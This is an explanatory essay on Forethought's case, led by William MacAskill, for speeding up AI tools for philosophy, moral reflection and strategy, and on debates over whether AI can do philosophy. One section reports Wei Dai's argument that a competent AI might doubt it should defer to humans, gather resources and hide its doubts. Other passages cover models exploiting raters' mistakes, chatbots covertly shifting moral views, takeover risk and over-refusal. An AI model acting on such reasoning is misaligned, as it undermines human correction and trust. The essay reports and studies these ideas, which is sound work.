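# Forethought and William MacAskill on using AI for philosophy, moral reflection and strategy

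## What does Forethought argue, and why not leave the hard questions to a later superintelligence?

Forethought is a small research nonprofit in Oxford that studies how people might handle the arrival of AI systems far more capable than themselves. Its funding comes from private donations, according to its *About us* page. Since March 2025, several of its researchers have argued that people should speed up the development of AI tools that help with philosophy, moral reflection and large-scale strategy, so that the tools are available before people face the decisions that need them. The idea grew out of a paper by two of these researchers, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. MacAskill, a senior research fellow at Forethought, was previously an associate professor of moral philosophy at Oxford and co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the use of evidence and careful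 reasoning to do the most good. Moorhouse, a Forethought researcher when the paper came out, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied long-term risks, and at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy.

In this debate, superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers or users intend. An intelligence explosion is a period when AI that can do research drives very rapid progress, first in AI and then in technology generally.

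In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that an intelligence explosion would force people to make a series of decisions in quick succession, and that for some of those decisions superintelligent help would come too late or go to the wrong people. They reject the view, held by many who expect superintelligence, that the outcome depends entirely on alignment, with humanity losing control for good if it fails and AI solving the remaining problems if it succeeds.

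### A century of progress in a decade

Human research effort, meaning the number of researchers weighted by their productivity, grows by at most about 4% a year, and slowing population growth limits how long that growth can last. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort in the same unit, as the number of human researchers working remotely who could contribute as much.

In 2025 they estimated that AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year. Running a model of a given ability was getting roughly ten times cheaper each year. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in late 2022, at first cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and less than three years later a better model cost about four cents. Meanwhile, the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If each chip can run ten times as many copies of a model,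 and there is 2.5 times as much computing power, the AI workforce becomes 25 times as large. That is growth of 2,400% a year, 600 times the growth rate of human research effort.

That difference hardly matters while AI contributes little to research, but it becomes very important once the two workforces are equal in size. At these rates, over the following year human effort grows from 1 to 1.04 and AI effort from 1 to 25, so the total grows 13-fold.

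More research effort does not bring progress in equal measure, because researchers find the easy ideas first and because people working side by side duplicate one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both with a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ, set at 0.75, accounts for duplication, and β, set at 2.4, accounts for how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. To raise the growth rate tenfold immediately, S must increase by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To keep the growth rate there while ideas get harder to find, S must then grow 40% a year, or about 29-fold over ten years. A century of progress in a decade therefore takes about a 600-fold increase in research effort (21.5 × 29), close to one doubling a year.

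Their conservative scenario easily exceeds that threshold. It assumes that AI matches human researchers only after training runs have stopped getting bigger, and that AI never starts a self-sustaining cycle of improving its own software. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. In the model, that is enough for more than three hundred years of progress.

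The physical world is a more serious obstacle, because drug trials take time and laboratories need equipment as well as ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance quickly while drug development lags, and that abundant AI labour could design much better experiments. To be safe, they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold. In a footnote, though, they describe a more pessimistic model, which they credit to the economist Philip Trammell, in which extra researchers soon run out of useful work to do in parallel. On that model, a ten million-fold increase lifts technological growth to 19.6% a year, not far above the 15% that a tenfold speed-up requires, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case is then no longer clear. Their forecast leaves much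 more room for error about the growth of AI labour than about how far thinking can replace experiments.

The growth figures are rough estimates from 2025. Even for the computing power used in the largest training runs, one of the better-measured trends, the 90% confidence interval for 2022 to 2024 ran from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold growth a year. By late 2026, AI was doing much of the coding in AI research but little of the work of deciding its direction. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and that the company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress.

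### Why human judgement becomes the bottleneck

People and most of their institutions do not speed up when technology does. If they did, history would run the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining the years from 1925 to 2025 with all the same technological change, but with every person awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day. That is a tenth of a normal waking day, so people would have a tenth of the time to understand each new development and decide what to do about it.

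They also imagine the century's events happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project would start in October 1926, and the first bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Official procedures are also slow to adapt. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and even during the pandemic, its meeting on emergency use of Pfizer's COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results.

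MacAskill and Moorhouse define grand challenges as developments that force consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions. Their list includes AI takeover, engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones, rulers who can replace human soldiers with loyal machines, a scramble for resources in space, and the treatment of AI systems that may have feelings. Several of these depend on questions that philosophers have debated for decades without agreement, and the authors expect new ones that nobody has thought of.

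### The case for waiting, and the reply

Forethought itself raises the main objection, which is that alignment is the only work worth doing now. On this argument, a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make all other preparation useless, whereas people could hand their other problems to an aligned one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that many problems can be left to a later superintelligence. Someone searching for new drugs by hand today will help only until AI gets good at drug discovery, after which the early work will matter little. But they argue that waiting fails in three kinds of case.

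Some challenges arise before superintelligence is available to help with them. For example, a group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. If that group also controlled the more powerful systems that followed, nobody else could use those systems to restore the balance of power.

In other cases, the chance to deal with a challenge comes long before the challenge itself. The last major international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so rules that governments write this decade could still bind them when settlement of other star systems becomes possible. Treaties also take years to negotiate, and officials stay in their posts for years. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner would have no reason to sign afterwards. For example, the United States and China could in principle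 agree now to share the gains from superintelligence, since each may prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it.

Early work can also affect when AI help arrives, what it is like and who can use it. During an explosion, having AI tools a few months earlier could provide a huge amount of useful AI labour when it is most needed. Forethought's later proposals for specific AI tools rest on this reasoning. Procurement and privacy rules may prevent the officials who most need the best systems from using them. A politician will make different decisions with an AI adviser that flatters them than with one that presses them to think again, and developers are setting those habits now. It is also not yet settled whether the public will have access to superintelligent advice or whether only a few company heads and governments will.

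This reply will not persuade people who think alignment is likely to fail. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. On that view, preparing for the other grand challenges helps only in the unlikely event that humans stay in control. MacAskill and Moorhouse call takeover a substantial and neglected risk but leave it to other authors, so their case is addressed to readers who think alignment has a fair chance of succeeding.

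### Digital minds and nanotechnology

One example is the legal status of digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences or interests of their own. Companies will probably build such systems in vast numbers before anyone knows whether they are sentient, since scientists have no agreed criteria for consciousness even in living things. Commercial pressure will make the evidence less reliable, because customers who want companions will reward systems that act as if they have feelings, and owners who want a productive workforce have reason to train it to deny having any, or to prefer servitude. People will therefore be making practical decisions about these systems, if only by default, before a superintelligence can advise them.

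Those decisions may be hard to undo. If digital minds count as property, many businesses will come to depend on owning them. If every running copy gets a vote, power will pass to whichever systems copy themselves fastest, and those systems can then vote on any proposal to change the rule. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore list digital minds among the challenges where the opportunity to act may end early. Later advice could also suffer, because an adviser whose developers trained it to insist that AI systems have no interests would be a poor judge of whether they do.

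The nature of consciousness might still be a good question to leave to later AI. Interim rules about digital minds are harder to postpone, because a country that has none is already treating those minds as property. MacAskill and Moorhouse want research now into which rights would be desirable and under what conditions, along with minimum design standards, such as the ability to refuse tasks for good reason. They do not favour granting as many rights as possible. A right to hold property might give AI systems less reason to seize power, but political rights could make a takeover easier.

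Nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble objects atom by atom, could make medicines or weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it late in the explosion and see limited value in preparing now, beyond having a few people learn the field. They conclude the same about technology for reshaping human preferences, but there the conclusion is harder to accept. They describe how a believer could use such technology to make a conviction permanent, and to fix it in the next generation as well. Deciding which problems can wait depends on guesses about which technology arrives first, and if this one came a few years sooner than they expect, some of the damage would be done before better advice was available.

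### What a moral mistake could cost

MacAskill thinks survival alone would not make these decisions safe. His essay series *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), which includes two essays written with Moorhouse, splits the value of the future into two factors: the chance that humanity avoids a near-term catastrophe, and how good the future is if it does. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80% and the surviving future is worth 10% of the best one feasible, figures he describes as close to his own views. Removing all risk of catastrophe would then add 2% of the best feasible value (0.2 × 0.1). Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (0.8 × 0.9), or 36 times as much.

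Nearly all of that ratio comes from the 10%, which looks very low. To defend it, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a world that most people would call a utopia: a hundred billion happy people, free to live as they like, at peace and with little animal suffering. They then list ways this world could still fall far short without its inhabitants noticing. If each additional happy life makes the world better, a civilisation that stays in one solar system gives up almost all the value it could have had. If digital minds matter morally and people own them like software, most of the population may be living much worse than it could. If pleasant experience is all that makes a life go well, rich lives full of striving waste resources. If knowledge and friendship matter too, a future of blissful machines without either loses most of its value.

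A toy model illustrates the idea by treating the value of the future as the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor scores 0.5, but the expected product is only about 0.03, compared with 0.48 for the best feasible future, because one low factor pulls down the whole product. Much of this result depends on the factors being independent. If all five rose and fell together, the expected value would be one sixth, or about 0.17. A society that reasons well about ethics would presumably do better on all of them at once, which makes the outlook less bleak and good reasoning more valuable.

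An optimist can answer that abundance and freedom are most of what matters, or that people with enough time and resources will converge on the right values and act on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this convergence is unlikely by default, partly because the first people able to lock in their values may do so after barely examining them. The argument does not depend on objective moral truths, since someone who rejects those can still treat anything they would regret after ideal reflection as a mistake. MacAskill is less sure that anyone can do much about the problem. He considers this the strongest argument against his position, and it is why he ranks work on better futures only "in the same ballpark" as work on survival.

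MacAskill thinks people today have almost no idea what the best future would look like, so he aims first for what he calls viatopia rather than offering a blueprint. Viatopia is a state of society that can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. The risk of extinction or permanent ruin would be very low, many moral outlooks could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully while their options were still open. One version is a "long reflection", in which humanity works out what it values before making irreversible choices.

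## How would AI help with philosophy, reflection and strategy be brought forward?

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Forethought, 2025), published three days after MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, sets out a plan for making AI help arrive sooner. They argue that some AI tools would help people reach existential security, a state in which the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin is low and stays low, and that anyone worried about the risks can speed up their development instead of waiting for the market to supply them.

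This is a form of differential development, which means speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones. In the *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt say they would rather speed up good applications than slow down dangerous ones, because slowing a technology down means working against people who want it, often for good reasons, and if one developer holds back, another may step in. Speeding a technology up doesn't require anyone's permission, which also makes it easy to speed up something dangerous by mistake, as Vaintrob pointed out in a podcast conversation with Moorhouse.

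### Tools for bargaining, defence and thinking

Some of the tools would help groups reach agreements that serve everyone involved. In one version that Vaintrob described to Moorhouse, each party to a negotiation has an AI delegate informed of that party's priorities. The delegates go through a huge number of draft deals and bring the promising ones to the humans. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that coordination tools could also help a clique hold on to power, or let one side extort another by binding itself to carry out a threat.

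Other tools would directly address known dangers. They include AI that does alignment research, AI that strengthens information security, and screening systems that stop people from synthesising dangerous viruses.

The remaining group, which Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt call epistemic, would help people see what is coming and judge what to do about it. It includes forecasting, fact-checking and "AI for philosophy". AI for philosophy could help a person reflect, or it could try to answer a hard question itself. For example, an official drafting rules on digital minds might use a reflection assistant to discover that two of her convictions conflict. An AI philosopher would instead try to work out whether digital minds can suffer, and give her its argument. Its answer would be only as good as its reasoning, but the assistant could be useful even if it is a mediocre philosopher, because it leaves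 the conclusion to her.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt include philosophy because they fear moral errors that are catastrophic but hard to notice, and because a superintelligence with poor philosophical foundations could go wrong. They say much less about how to speed philosophy up. When asked about open questions, Vaintrob said she felt "fairly confused" about what accelerating moral philosophy would look like once the researchers are AI systems.

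### Why a few months could matter

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think people may bring important applications forward by only weeks or a few months when the tools have obvious commercial value, and by many months or even years when they are harder to imagine or sell. Gains of decades are unlikely.

Even a small gain could matter. Suppose AI that can manipulate voters on a large scale is due in month 20, and a tool that reliably flags the manipulation is due in month 22. Voters would be unprotected for two months. If extra work brings the tool forward by three months, it arrives in month 19, and people have a month to start using it before the danger appears.

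Delays also matter more when progress is fast. At MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of 25-fold annual growth, AI research effort more than doubles every three months, so a tool that reaches its users three months late may be far behind what is possible.

The race in the example fits a philosophy assistant less well than some other tools, because there is no single rival capability that it must arrive before. It has to be ready before people settle questions such as whether digital minds can be property, and nobody knows when that will be.

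### Four ways to speed up a philosophy assistant

Models improve fastest at tasks for which developers have good examples and a way to score attempts. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting records of known mistakes, along with the working notes and conversations that researchers rarely publish. For a philosophy assistant, that could mean abandoned drafts, referees' reports, and published arguments paired with the objections that refuted them. Philosophy is harder to score because an argument has no clear result like the win or loss that let AlphaGo learn Go by playing against itself.

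Developers can also build scaffolding, the software around a model that splits a task into steps and gives the model tools. One copy of a model might draft an argument, another look for counterexamples, and another check that the revised argument still answers the original question. Vaintrob recalled a 2023 paper from the research group Epoch, which found that improvements of this kind, made after a model's main training, could help as much as increasing the computing power used for that training 5- to 30-fold.

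Assigning more computing power to this work could bring it forward. As AI takes over more research, progress in each field will depend increasingly on how much computing power it gets. A company could reserve some for moral philosophy, but it would earn little from this. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore want to win over the future decision-makers before the choice comes up.

Even an excellent AI assistant helps only if people use it. A minister, for example, may need stronger privacy than a public chatbot offers and a reason to trust the advice. Vaintrob thinks people will particularly regret starting late on work on adoption, because institutions change slowly.

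Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already focus on such tools, and that more than half could reasonably do so later. They reason that tool-builders can work in parallel, whereas people in politics compete for a few ways to have influence, and that good tools would direct far more labour than the builders could supply themselves. Vaintrob later called the 30% "a loose number" and guessed that it meant at least a fivefold increase. The argument supports more work in this area but gives no reason to prefer 30% to 15%.

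### The Socratic coach and the forecasting service

In early 2026, Forethought published a series describing possible tools, hoping to inspire people to build them. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) introduces the series. The tool closest to "AI for philosophy" is reflection scaffolding, which *Design Sketches* (2026) on "angels-on-the-shoulder" describes as a patient Socratic coach.

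The coach would first build a picture of the user's psychology, stored privately on the user's device, and agree with the user on what kind of support to give. In conversation, the user would do most of the talking. The coach would keep most of its thinking out of sight, then ask a question, repeat back something it had heard, or push back on a claim that seemed wrong. It would help the user separate "what I want" from "what I think I should want", and check in later on how a decision had turned out. The aim is to help the user make decisions they will still endorse afterwards.

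Forethought suggests starting with a narrow market, such as people deciding whether to move cities for a job or leave a partner. That is a sensible place to start, but these decisions are very different from questions about the ethics of digital minds. A coach that works from the user's own values may also fail to correct a shared blind spot, and Forethought accepts that people can make decisions that they endorse but that are bad for the world. Related sketches describe a system that briefs a decision-maker as an expert chief of staff would, and a "guardian angel" that might, for example, step in before someone sends an angry email.

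For strategy, Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness proposes a forecasting service as easy to use as a search engine. A user might ask how good British AI will be in two years. The system would turn that into several precise questions, look up how often similar things have happened, search for recent evidence and return probabilities. Forethought judged that AI forecasters were already comparable to strong human forecasters, but did not reliably recognise when a question was too unlike anything they had seen.

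A second tool would simulate a proposed policy hundreds of times, with AI playing the people involved and a "game master" deciding what follows from their choices. A third would search public records for the likely motives behind a company's or government's announcement. Forecasts are the easiest of these to improve, because people can eventually check them against what happened. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until then, and a bias in the game master would distort every run. None of the three tools addresses what a government ought to aim for.

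### Does talking to an AI improve people's thinking?

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the Socratic coach. The researchers randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute activities before an online discussion in groups of three. Some participants talked with a neutral chatbot that asked what they knew about the topic, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The discussion topics were live facial recognition by police, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and ending federal funding for public broadcasting.

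The chatbot groups scored higher on an index of discussion quality based on giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and seeking common ground. They scored 0.31 standard deviations above the video groups and 0.27 above the writing groups, which are small to moderate effects. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The benefit appeared only where group members disagreed at the start. Writing alone did not detectably improve the discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did.

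The same language model coached people and scored their messages in this experiment, so the coaching may partly have led people to write in a style it scores highly. A comparison with a second model and a human check of 108 messages supported the scores. The larger limitation is that the index measures how people argue, so a group could score well while agreeing on something false.

Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, randomly assigned 400 people to a Socratic conversation about intellectual humility or to a chat of similar length about something else. Intellectual humility is the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong and open to revision. The Socratic group's average score rose by 0.19 points more than the other group's on a seven-point scale, and the gap was the same two weeks later. In the Socratic group,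 14.5% of people improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 4.5% in the other group. However, the scores come from a questionnaire, and a conversation about the merits of humility may just have taught people to describe themselves as humble.

*Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), which describes a chatbot for teaching argumentative writing, cites an earlier experiment in which AI gave feedback as either questions or direct explanations. The questions helped people identify logically flawed statements more accurately, though spotting such flaws is only a small part of philosophy.

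Chatbots can also change moral views in whatever direction their designers choose. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements. Their ratings moved in the intended direction, towards strictness or leniency, and had moved further two weeks later. Participants did not notice that the chatbot was meant to shift their views, and they liked it no less than a neutral one. The sample is small, but the result raises a problem for the Socratic coach, because users may be unable to tell a good coach from a manipulative one, the kind of tool Forethought calls a "fallen angel".

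### Paying AI to do philosophy

MacAskill has also considered a more direct approach, in which donors buy the work. In the July 2026 Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and Tom Davidson, another senior research fellow, discuss the case for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion rather than before it. The research is still at an early stage. Investments might grow 10- to 100-fold in the meantime. The money could also be easier to use, because charities now struggle to hire, whereas donors could then buy as much AI labour as their budgets allowed.

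Donors could also choose what the AI researchers study. The episode's examples include biodefence and neglected "armchair" subjects such as population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people.

The following month, the charitable funding platform Manifund published an objection by Carol N (2026), *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. A draft of MacAskill's argument suggested that a large donor might give away about 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while Carol N proposes 30–50%. Suppose a donor's $1 billion would be half of all the philanthropic funding available this year. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, other donors' shares in AI companies will have grown too, and the $10 billion may be only 1% of the $1 trillion then available each year.

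That calculation assumes that a gift's effect depends on its share of all giving. This is plausible for popular causes but less so for population ethics, which the new donors may ignore. Carol N also argues that organisations need time to learn what works and to earn trust, and that by the time AI can replace their staff, humans may have little influence left. These points are harder to answer. MacAskill shares part of this worry, saying the whole argument might fail if good philanthropy depends on learning step by step from experience, which extra AI labour cannot speed up. He also favours spending now on whatever makes later giving faster and more effective. For philosophy, that would presumably include the datasets and trust-building that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want.

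### Spillovers, markets and obsolescence

Work on helpful tools could also speed up AI in general, and so bring the dangers closer. In the invented example, suppose the extra work brings the manipulative AI forward by three months, to month 17. The protective tool arrives in month 19, two months too late. The tool arrives first only if the extra work brings the manipulative AI forward by less than one month.

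Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that tools such as automated negotiators are peripheral to AI research, so their effect on its pace should be tiny. If a tool would have larger spillovers, they would weigh the lost time against the benefit. The spillovers from a philosophy assistant would depend on what was built. A better interface would hardly affect AI research, but a new way to train models on questions without checkable answers could be useful throughout it.

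The market might also build the tools anyway. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that the market will often catch up, or that their investment may displace someone else's, but they think the adjustment could take a year or two. They would concentrate on tools that companies have little reason to build. Tools for philosophy fit that description well, but tools for personal coaching may not, since many people already use ordinary chatbots for coaching.

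Better general models may make specialised tools obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Vaintrob replies that a short-lived tool can still be valuable if it is available during a critical period. This reply works better for some levers than for others, because scaffolding for one model may be useless with the next, while a good dataset or an official's habit of consulting an adviser could outlast several generations of models. Forethought also accepts that a dedicated coach may be no better than a standard chatbot, in which case Forethought would try to influence the companies that make the chatbots.

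### Who would use the advice?

Forethought warns that its strategic-awareness tools could help people scheme at others' expense, and could help "unsavoury actors" at least as much as society at large. If forecasts keep improving as users spend more on computing power, the richest users will get the best forecasts and can use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Forethought's best guess is that the tools would still do more good than harm, especially if many people have them.

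That condition may be hard to meet. Forethought expects the main users to be governments, companies and other large organisations, because the tools take time to use and may be expensive to run. The public would benefit mostly indirectly, for instance through better journalism, while a ruler planning to seize power would have direct access from the start.

Even leaders with better intentions may ignore AI advice. Forethought concedes that the people with the most to gain from a reflection coach may be the least likely to want one, and that this matters most for decision-makers in governments and AI companies. It suggests presenting the guardian angel as a way to catch silly mistakes, since an offer to improve someone's judgement can sound patronising. Tools for organisations also need someone inside the organisation who will risk their reputation by backing them.

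Vaintrob, who described herself as quite worried about adoption, also suggests improving the AI systems people already use. Her example is a public benchmark that measures how much better informed people are after talking to each system. Developers would want to rank first on it. A leader who already used a chatbot would then get better advice without seeking out a special tool, but could still ignore it.

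## Can AI become good at philosophy when the answers cannot be checked?

Advice from an AI philosopher is worth having only if its reasoning is sound, and someone has to be able to check that. Mathematicians can check proofs with software. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 337 AI-generated results on open problems, according to Justin Weinberg's *Those OpenAI Math Results* (2026) on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that the release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate solutions to certain hard problems. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought OpenAI's writing was so bad that nobody could read it without AI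 help. The proof is still correct, and mathematicians can rely on it before they understand it.

Philosophers can use part of this method. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that sets out each argument's premises, records objections and uses Lean to check the arguments it has formalized. But Lean can only show that a conclusion follows from its premises.

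*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) includes an argument with a flaw that a proof checker would not detect. Many philosophers think that nobody can derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The argument is meant to do so from two premises, that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The logic is valid, but a reader has to notice that the second premise is not purely factual, because some of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are about what people ought to do.

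Cooper and colleagues call such questions conceptual. Nobody has access to the right answer or an accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments. Philosophers also consider where an argument came from. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that the fact that an expert wrote a text is itself evidence that its view deserves attention, even if an AI could have produced the same words.

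### The same problem in alignment research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. "Number-go-up" work is the easiest to judge, because the main question is whether a precise measure improved. Carlsmith thinks much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have long experience judging. Conceptual alignment research, such as working out what an aligned AI should aim for, is harder to judge because people have to assess the arguments directly.

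AI's recent record in research fits this division. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, that public benchmarks already measure. They also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours on the same benchmarks, and the best AI methods beat the human ones. AI did worse on work without a benchmark. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents wrote papers on the subjects of two existing studies, and the original researchers reviewed the agents' papers. The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One reviewer complained that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal could work. Two papers are a very small sample, but this was a mistake of judgement that no benchmark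 would have caught.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, sees little need to speed up the automation of alignment experiments, because companies are already building the skills it requires in order to automate AI research generally. He thinks conceptual work, including benchmark design, needs more help because it gives no verifiable signal of progress. If experiments become easy to run first, AI researchers could become very efficient at improving scores on a poor measure of alignment. He thinks speeding up conceptual research is probably good overall, though it could also contribute to dangerous technologies.

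### Why Wei Dai expects philosophy to lag

Wei Dai is a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, and he has written about AI safety and decision theory for many years. He favours a long pause in AI development, partly because he doubts that AI's philosophical ability will keep up with its other abilities.

Dai sees philosophy as work on confusing problems, such as what the right theory of decision-making is, using methods that people can apply but do not understand well. For example, philosophers can often recognise a good argument but cannot say precisely what makes it good. Dai thinks people may need much better answers in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how its problems can be solved, before they can trust AI on the most important questions about the future.

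In June 2026, he discussed this with Moorhouse on Forethought's podcast, including whether AI's competence in philosophy and strategy must fall dangerously far behind its competence in coding, mathematics and science. We might expect a gap because developers have no correct answers to reward in philosophy, so they must mostly reward what human raters approve of. A rater who misses a flaw gives a bad argument the same reward as a good one. An AI that gets better at persuasion will gain more reward by exploiting such mistakes.

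The Aunt Dahlia example shows how easily this could happen. One critique of it is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so the critique is mistaken, though it sounds right. The three human experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave it 0.9 and called it devastating. A tired human rater could make the same mistake, and training would then reinforce it.

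Dai also worries about what he calls illegible problems, crucial issues that almost nobody has noticed. Raters who could not see why such a problem mattered would probably give little approval to an AI that raised it.

AI might still become good at philosophy without anyone having a good theory of how philosophy works, just as people made progress in science long before they had a good theory of how science works. Dai's argument is stronger as a warning about trust, because without an explicit account of good philosophy, people may not know whether the AI has succeeded.

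### Can an AI be both obedient and philosophically competent?

Dai also argues that making an AI more aligned can make it a worse philosopher. The argument starts from metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any are objectively true. Philosophers have not settled these questions, so a competent thinker should be uncertain about them.

Some of the positions that remain open imply that an AI should not always defer to humans. If there are objective moral truths, the AI should presumably follow them when people get them wrong. If an agent's real values are whatever it would endorse after ideal reflection, the AI's values might differ from any human's. An AI that is certain it should defer has therefore dismissed views that nobody has refuted, which is a philosophical failing. A competent AI might doubt that it should defer, and might even prefer to gather resources and keep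 its options open until it understood morality better, as Dai thinks a competent human should.

Developers have strong reasons to train such doubts away. Dai fears that this would distort the AI's reasoning, for example by making it deny that moral truths exist or profess uncertainty without applying it to its own values. The AI could also learn to hide its doubts.

The argument assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs affect what it does. Developers might weaken that connection by having one system do philosophical research, another use the results to advise people, and ordinary tools just follow instructions. Doubt also need not lead to disobedience, because an AI that is unsure of its values has reason to distrust its own judgement and might conclude that humans should be able to correct it. But it could revise that conclusion later, so developers who want reliable obedience would not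 find this very reassuring.

Some evidence suggests that training for obedience affects moral judgement. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Seth Lazar describes an experiment by his research group at Johns Hopkins University in which users asked for help getting around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd. The experiment also included requests that a model ought to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, while Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better. Lazar blames training rather than a lack of ability, and the difference between companies suggests that developers can avoid at least some of the damage.

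Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, agrees that alignment is partly a philosophical problem, since AIs will face questions that humans cannot answer for them. But he rejects the idea that developers must build an AI they would trust as dictator of the universe. He wants AIs that do "human-like philosophy", which is a more modest goal than finding the truth by whatever means. Careful human judgement is also better evidence that an AI reasons as humans do than that it has found the truth. However, such an AI may also share the moral mistakes that worry MacAskill and Moorhouse.

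### Adelstein's case for optimism

Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at Forethought who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), he gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He thinks that even AIs that fall short would probably get closer than humans do.

His first reason is that philosophy needs few experiments, so it would avoid the delays that slow fields such as drug development. Dai grants that this may speed philosophy up. But speed helps only if the thinking is good, since fast reasoning from a mistaken starting point produces a lot of mistaken philosophy.

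Adelstein argues mainly by analogy with humans. People know many things they cannot verify directly, such as that stars continue to exist after they pass beyond the visible universe. He thinks they have philosophical knowledge too, such as knowing that average utilitarianism is false. That view holds that the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, and their philosophical ability came as a by-product of general intelligence. Developers can deliberately aim for philosophical ability, so AI should be able to do better.

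The weak point is that humans are judging their own beliefs. If people share a mistaken intuition, they will count it as knowledge and count an AI that shares it as competent. Adelstein accepts that reasoning might only make beliefs more consistent and leave wrong starting points in place. He also considers whether an AI without consciousness could understand why pain is bad. He answers that models pick up many human intuitions from their training data, and that people could build conscious AIs if necessary.

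Finally, a world with advanced AI could put vast amounts of intellectual labour into designing better methods. This may be circular, as Adelstein acknowledges, because designing a reliable method might already require the ability to answer questions whose answers nobody can check.

### How well do current models reason about ethics and philosophy?

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from MoReBench, a benchmark for which professional philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each moral dilemma should make. Leading models' analyses covered only about 70% of those points. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought the comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written lists and the models had written essays, so they asked the models for lists too. On 100 dilemmas, the lists from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84–89%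 of the philosophers' points.

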